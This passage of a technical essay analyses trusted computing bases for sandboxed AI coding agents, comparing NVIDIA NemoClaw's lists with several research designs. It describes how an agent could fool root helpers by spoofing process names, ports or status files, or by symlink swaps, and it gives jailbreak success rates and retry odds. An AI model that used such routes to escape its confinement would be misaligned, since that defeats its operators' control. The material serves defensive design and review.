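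Reviewing components one at a time is less convincing, because two components that are each correct can produce a wrong result when combined. In Zheng and Yang's example, a gateway approves a payment to a merchant under a short name. An adapter then replaces the name with an account number that belongs to an attacker. A final check confirms that the adapter signed the payment and that nobody has altered it since, so the money goes to the attacker.

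Zheng and Yang tested this kind of failure with 2,560 generated attacks. A system with a policy gateway and a final check on the exact action, but nothing connecting the two, let 65.6% of the attacks through. Their full system let none through. They built the attacks from 32 types of fault they had chosen, so these figures don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. But the figures do show that good components can still let many attacks through when nothing connects them.

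Ana's launcher has a similar gap if its developer doesn't know that GitHub may ignore a wrong repository ID and issue a broader token. A reviewer who read only the launcher would find nothing wrong. Zheng and Yang propose writing down, for each component, what it assumes about its input, what it guarantees about its output, which fields it must preserve and which changes it may make. Reviewers can then check that each component's guarantees meet the next one's assumptions.

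### The components behind each property

Ana's company needs a separate list for each property that her session must satisfy. There are four:

- *Confinement*: the agent reaches only billing and the permitted hosts.
- *Stopping*: after Ana's stop order, the session causes no new effect.
- *Revocation*: after Ana revokes token T-88, nobody can start anything new with it.
- *Accountability*: the audit log shows truthfully who started the session and what it did outside her machine.

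The table assumes that the launcher, proxy and termination service run on Ana's machine, and that the revocation and audit services run on a company server. "Fault" means a mistake in the component is enough to break the property. "Takeover" means an attacker would have to control the component to break the property.

| Component | When it runs | Privilege | Inputs it accepts | Confinement | Stopping | Revocation | Accountability |
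|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and kernel | Always | Everything on Ana's machine | Boot files, drivers | Fault | Fault | Takeover | Takeover |
| Build pipeline | Before the session | Produces every trusted program | Source code, compilers, packages | Fault | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| Rights and policy files | Read at launch | None | Administrators' edits | Fault | – | – | – |
| Identity provider | At logins | Can vouch for any employee | Passwords, keys, staff records | Takeover | Takeover | Fault | Fault |
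| Launcher | First three seconds | Root | Ana's request, policy files, services' replies | Fault | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| Token issuer | At launch | Can issue a token for any company repository | The launcher's identity and request | Fault | – | Fault | – |
| Proxy and credential broker | Whole session | Holds T-88 and the only network route | The agent's requests, the session's list of rights | Fault | Fault | – | Fault |
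| Hosting service | During and after the session | Stores every repository | Tokens from the issuer | Fault | Fault | Fault | Fault |
| Termination service | Whole session | Root | Stop orders, the clock, the session's cgroup | Takeover | Fault | Takeover | Fault |
| Revocation service | Until the token expires | Can cancel tokens but not issue them | Revocation orders, session numbers | – | – | Fault | Fault |
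| Audit service | During the session and for years after | Stores the records | Other trusted services' records | – | – | – | Fault |
| Administrators | Any time | Can change most of the above | Colleagues' requests | Fault | Fault | Fault | Fault |

The shortest list, the one for stopping, has eight entries, and the launcher is only one of them. Seven entries can break all four properties. These seven include the build pipeline, although no part of it runs during the session.

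The entries without a mark also show where a design choice has kept a component out of the base. The proxy can't break revocation because the hosting service cancels T-88 too. The revocation service can't break confinement because it can only take authority away. The harness and the model that writes the fix don't appear at all.

A reviewer should especially question the accepted inputs. For example, NemoClaw's proxy can allow a network connection for one program and refuse it for another. According to NVIDIA, it identifies the program from the kernel's record of its file, the processes that started it, and a hash taken when the program is first used. Such a hash should detect a later replacement of the program, but not a program that was already malicious at first use.

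Several rows that look separate are joined by something they share:

- Anyone who gets root on Ana's machine controls the launcher, the proxy and the termination service.
- Anyone who controls the company server can leave T-88 working and record that it was cancelled.
- The company that hosts the code may also issue the tokens, as GitHub does, so one break-in can affect both.
- If one key signs updates for all the company's trusted programs, someone who steals it can replace every one of them.
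- One administrator's login may open all of the company's own systems.

Published systems also combine several trusted jobs in one component. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes a deployed system (2026) in which one management server evaluates policy, produces signed statements about what happened and runs the verifier that checks them. The signing keys never leave a separate key service, but an attacker who controlled the server could presumably still request signatures. Customers can verify an exported copy of the records themselves, outside the server. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview* describes a single gateway in OpenShell that coordinates credentials, network policy, model access and the sandbox's lifecycle. Ana's table lists those jobs in four or five different rows.

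The invented 4% figure holds only if flaws are independent. Where components share a host, a key or an administrator, one failure can cause several of them to fail, and the figure moves back towards the figure for a single program.

### NVIDIA's list for NemoClaw

NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base for Lifecycle and Shields Control* gives a much more detailed list for a much narrower purpose. It covers restarting an agent's gateway (a long-running process that serves the agent) and changing "Shields", which lock the agent's settings and stored state. The agent should have no authority over either operation.

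NVIDIA trusts the operator, NemoClaw's command-line program on the host, OpenShell's control software, the container runtime (such as Docker) and the fixed contents of the sandbox's image. It doesn't trust the agent, settings or state the agent can write, changeable environment variables, status files written under the sandbox's user ID, or replies from the network.

The component map has nine rows. OpenClaw and Hermes are two of the agents that NemoClaw runs.

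| Component | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| State directory guard | Sandbox, as root | Locks and unlocks the agent's stored state and checks the result |
| Permission repair | Sandbox, at start-up | Restores the normal permissions on OpenClaw's writable settings |
| OpenClaw settings guard | Sandbox, as root | Seals and unseals OpenClaw's settings |
| Gateway controller | Sandbox, as root | Identifies the gateway process, stops it and checks its replacement |
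| Scheduled-job controller | Sandbox, as root, with a check inside Hermes | Holds back Hermes's restored jobs until it has validated them |
| Transition lock | Host, as the operator | Allows one Shields change at a time |
| Timer lock | Host, as the operator | Prevents an old timer from authorising a later change |
| Lock verifier | Host, as the operator | Checks permissions and file hashes before NemoClaw reports that Shields are up |
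| Hermes settings guard | Sandbox, with root for some actions | Protects Hermes's secrets and settings during changes and restarts |

For each row, NVIDIA also lists the inputs the component may trust. The state directory guard, for example, accepts a short list of actions on fixed paths. The nine rows don't cover the whole trusted computing base. NVIDIA names two "adjacent trusted entry points" outside them, and the OpenClaw guard relies on an installed copy of Node.js and a parser for older settings files.

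The document's most useful rule is that a changeable path, a status file, a process ID, a command line or a listening network port never grants authority by itself. An agent can write a status file, give its own process the gateway's name or listen on the gateway's port. If a root helper accepted any of these as proof, the agent could make the helper act on a process or file the agent chose.

NemoClaw therefore combines several pieces of evidence. When a root process supervises the gateway directly, NemoClaw compares the gateway's process ID with the kernel's record of when that process started, and checks that the process is the supervisor's child. When OpenShell manages the sandbox, NemoClaw also checks the parent process, user IDs, namespace, command line and process state, and whether the process owns the network port. It then signals the process through a pidfd where the platform supports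 one.

The file helpers also have safeguards against misuse by the agent. If the agent replaced its settings directory with a link to a system directory just before a root helper changed the permissions, a helper that followed the link would change the system directory's permissions instead. The helper would then be the agent's confused deputy. To guard against this, NemoClaw's helpers open the parent directory first, work from that open handle, reject links and check the result afterwards.

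If a proof fails or is ambiguous, NemoClaw stops the operation and doesn't report success. For example, a process with an empty command line is ambiguous because it might be a zombie (a dead process that the kernel hasn't yet cleared away) or it might be hiding its identity. NemoClaw ignores the process only if two separate readings both show a zombie with a single thread, and otherwise refuses to continue.

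NVIDIA's release notes show how hard the rule is to apply everywhere. In version 0.0.132, NemoClaw checks a sandbox's identity before deletion, but OpenShell then deletes the sandbox by name. Another program could give that name to a different sandbox between the check and the deletion, so NVIDIA tells operators to prevent this during clean-up.

### A limit that NVIDIA admits

The supervisor, the gateway and the agent all have the same user ID when OpenShell manages the sandbox. NVIDIA says its checks prevent accidental signals to the wrong process, but can't prove where a process came from if a malicious agent shares that ID. A launcher that stays alive under its agent's ID to enforce a time limit has the same weakness.

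NVIDIA says developers should remove the shared-ID controller once OpenShell provides either a root-owned supervisor or a separate ID for the gateway. Other temporary code also has removal conditions. For example, the parser for older settings can be removed when every supported OpenClaw configuration uses the stricter format. Setting such conditions is good practice because compatibility code in a trusted component otherwise tends to stay there after it is no longer needed.

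Reviewers must recheck the document whenever developers change a lifecycle helper, the Shields coordinator, a settings guard, a file's installed permissions, a process check or a test override. Changes to a listed component or rule also need focused tests before developers merge them, and a successful build doesn't count as a review.

NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base for Lifecycle Control*, which appears to be a newer version, has five components instead of nine. Shields are gone, and NVIDIA now says that NemoClaw doesn't keep an agent's settings or state unchangeable after set-up. NemoClaw restarts a gateway through the agent's own software and then checks that the gateway is healthy. The gateway controller is no longer listed, but the shared user ID remains, so NVIDIA seems to have dropped the job that needed the controller instead of meeting the condition for removing it. The list is shorter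 partly because NemoClaw now guarantees less. A company comparing two products by the size of their TCBs should therefore first check that both offer the same guarantees.

The older version leaves two attackers outside its boundary, one who has root on the host and one who replaces root-owned files in the sandbox's image. NVIDIA reasons that either attacker already controls the sandbox. That is true, but it means the host's kernel and the pipeline that builds the images are part of the base, and the map has no row for either. Neither version lists the components that confinement depends on. The newer one leaves the enforcement of file and network policy to OpenShell, so Ana's company would need a separate list for confinement.

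### Three research designs compared

Muruaga, Zheng and Yang, and Tong and colleagues each published a TCB list in August or September 2026 for a system that checks agents' actions. Their terms differ, but the lists can be lined up by function:

| Function | Muruaga | Zheng and Yang | Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of identity and authority | Identity provider | Issuers of the first grants | Signer of user approvals, registries of keys and roles |
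| Policy | Signed configuration | Current policy, rules for fields and transformations | Operation contracts and policy |
| Decision | Policy decision point | Verifier and permit issuer | Context checks and authority store |
| Enforcement | Gateway | The services that carry out effects | The component that holds the credential |
| Revocation | Not listed | Listed | Part of the authority store |
| Clock | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
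| Host machine | Not listed | Assumed secure, not listed | Listed for the prototype |
| Build pipeline | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

All three include a source of authority, a policy, a component that makes decisions and one that enforces them, but exclude the agent's model. None lists a service for killing processes, which is reasonable because they are meant to control effects, and a process that can cause no effect does little harm.

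Leaving the clock off the list is harder to defend. Muruaga's approvals and Zheng and Yang's permits both expire, so an attacker who sets the clock back may be able to use an old one. Tong and colleagues require a time source that detects this. The host machine matters even more, since an attacker who controls it can alter the gateway or the verifier in memory. Zheng and Yang state that they assume operating-system isolation around their trusted parts, but this still makes the isolation a trusted component, because the property fails if the assumption is false.

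Other short lists depend on assumptions in the same way. *Faramesh* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, has a TCB of three parts, but assumes that the programs carrying out actions obey its decisions. It puts privileged human operators outside the TCB and doesn't try to prevent misuse by them. *Right to History* treats its own small kernel as the whole TCB, but assumes that the processor and storage work. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) classes its approval console as "security-relevant" but outside the TCB. But if the console showed Ana one action and submitted her approval for another, the failure would be as bad as one inside the TCB. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a related design, includes more of its dependencies in its trusted list, among them the cloud provider's identity service and the access controls of every platform that the broker changes.

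A list of components can also be complete while the list of routes is not. Tong and colleagues require an inventory of these routes, covering every credential, network address and process that could produce a protected effect. Their prototype checked all 39 items in its inventory, and none failed. But it doesn't search for routes that somebody forgot to enter, and one forgotten route would be enough to bypass the whole system. To find such routes, Ana's company would do better to use AuthorityLens's method, which starts from possible outcomes and works back to whoever could cause them, than to ask developers what they remember.

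### When a model is part of the base

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the language model itself is a trusted component in many agent systems, and that this makes the trusted computing base probabilistic. They contrast it with a processor feature that stops the machine from running data as code. Developers can build on that feature only because it works every time.

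Christodorescu and colleagues give three reasons for concern about relying on a model to enforce a policy. A model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy. And because models work with continuous numbers internally, attackers can search systematically for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation.

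A small failure rate matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has even odds of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Muruaga cites a competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which the success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. By the same calculation, an attacker reaches even odds after 139 attempts on the most resistant model and 8 on the least. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may need fewer. Newer models may resist better.

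Whether this applies to Ana's session depends on what the model is used for. The model that writes the fix is outside the base, but a model that approves actions, as Codex's AI reviewer can, is inside it for any property that relies on the approval. The same is true of a classifier that sets the task grant.

Some designs obscure which components are trusted. Sharma and Shah put language models and classifiers outside the TCB and let ordinary code enforce the decisions. They acknowledge that some policies may still depend on a classifier, for example to decide whether a document is confidential. If the classifier gets this wrong, the enforcement code will reliably apply the wrong answer. The classifier is therefore in the TCB for the property that confidential documents stay inside the company, even though the design places it outside.

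Christodorescu and colleagues suggest correcting a model's decisions with reliable information from outside it. One system they cite uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. They doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on a probabilistic base.

Ana's company can avoid needing one by letting a model only *remove* authority. Suppose ordinary code first checks an action against the session's two rights, and an AI reviewer may then refuse the action but can't approve anything the code has rejected. Even if the reviewer performs badly, the agent never gets a third right. A reviewer's mistake either delays Ana or lets through a bad change to billing that her permissions already allowed. The same arrangement works for human approvers, who are also not very reliable.

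### What each kind of review establishes

Reading code is the best way to find unneeded authority. A reader can also notice that a design is wrong even when the program follows it exactly. But a review shows only that the reviewers found no problem in the version they read, and it provides much weaker evidence as the code grows.

Tests show what a program does in the cases somebody thought of. They are especially good at catching differences between the source code and the installed system. NVIDIA's tests of finished images, for example, check who owns each root helper and confirm that a program running as the sandbox's user can't start one. Zheng and Yang removed their system's checks one at a time to see which attacks got through. Removing the rule that authority may never grow let none through, because other checks caught the same attacks. A developer who relied on that test alone might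 delete the rule as useless, which could leave the system exposed if one of the other checks failed.

A formal proof covers every case, but only for a mathematical model and under stated assumptions. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden result, provided that the list of forbidden pairs is complete and the gateway handles one action at a time. The 39.9% figure shows what happens without a complete list. No computer has checked Muruaga's proofs, and Zheng and Yang haven't proved that their code matches their model. (InferNode's proofs leave the same gap between model and code.)

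None of these methods establishes that the running program is the one that was reviewed. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware measure the code it loads, usually as a hash, and sign the result so that another machine can check it. The token issuer could require this signed measurement from Ana's launcher and issue T-88 only if the hash matched the reviewed version.

Attestation doesn't show whether the code is good. Otsuka and colleagues point out that protected hardware faithfully runs whatever code it is given. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) uses such hardware to keep the cloud provider's software out of the TCB, which is a substantial gain. But its system assumes that a measured component behaves as measured, and doesn't defend against a later compromise.

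A measurement made at start-up can also be out of date by the time it matters. The certificate service that Unmitigated Risk describes makes a fresh statement for each certificate and ties the two together. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) extends attestation to whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its job. Anyone relying on this must trust the component that observes the actions and the rules it applies.

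Unmitigated Risk warns that attestation in a cloud data centre doesn't protect against a determined provider, because the provider has physical access to the machines. It recommends also publishing approved versions in a public append-only log. Apple does this for its Private Cloud Compute service, and users' devices connect only to machines whose measurements match the log. With this check, a company that installed a different launcher would have to publish it in the log, or users' devices would refuse to connect.

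### When to review again

A review is out of date as soon as something it relied on changes. NemoClaw is an early preview, and NVIDIA's release notes list changes to the handling of credentials, providers or sandbox identity in most versions from 0.0.132 to 0.0.140, so a list of trusted components made for the first of these versions would be a poor guide to the last.

NVIDIA's triggers are mostly changes to code, but changes to rules also need review. Zheng and Yang treat a change to a policy or a transformation rule as a change to security code, which should lead to a new review and a higher policy number. The system then rejects permits issued under the old policy. In AID-Guard, the inventory's maintainer must raise a similar number whenever a credential, address, process or network route changes.

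For Ana's session, a sensible set of triggers would be:

- a new version of any component in the table, or of a library that it uses
- a change to the policy files or to who can edit them
- a new way for requests to leave the session
- two components starting to share a host, a key or an administrator
- a change in what the hosting service does after it accepts a change to billing

The last of these is the easiest to miss. If someone sets up automatic deployment for billing, the agent can now change the live service, even though every trusted program still has the hash that reviewers approved and the launcher still grants exactly two rights.
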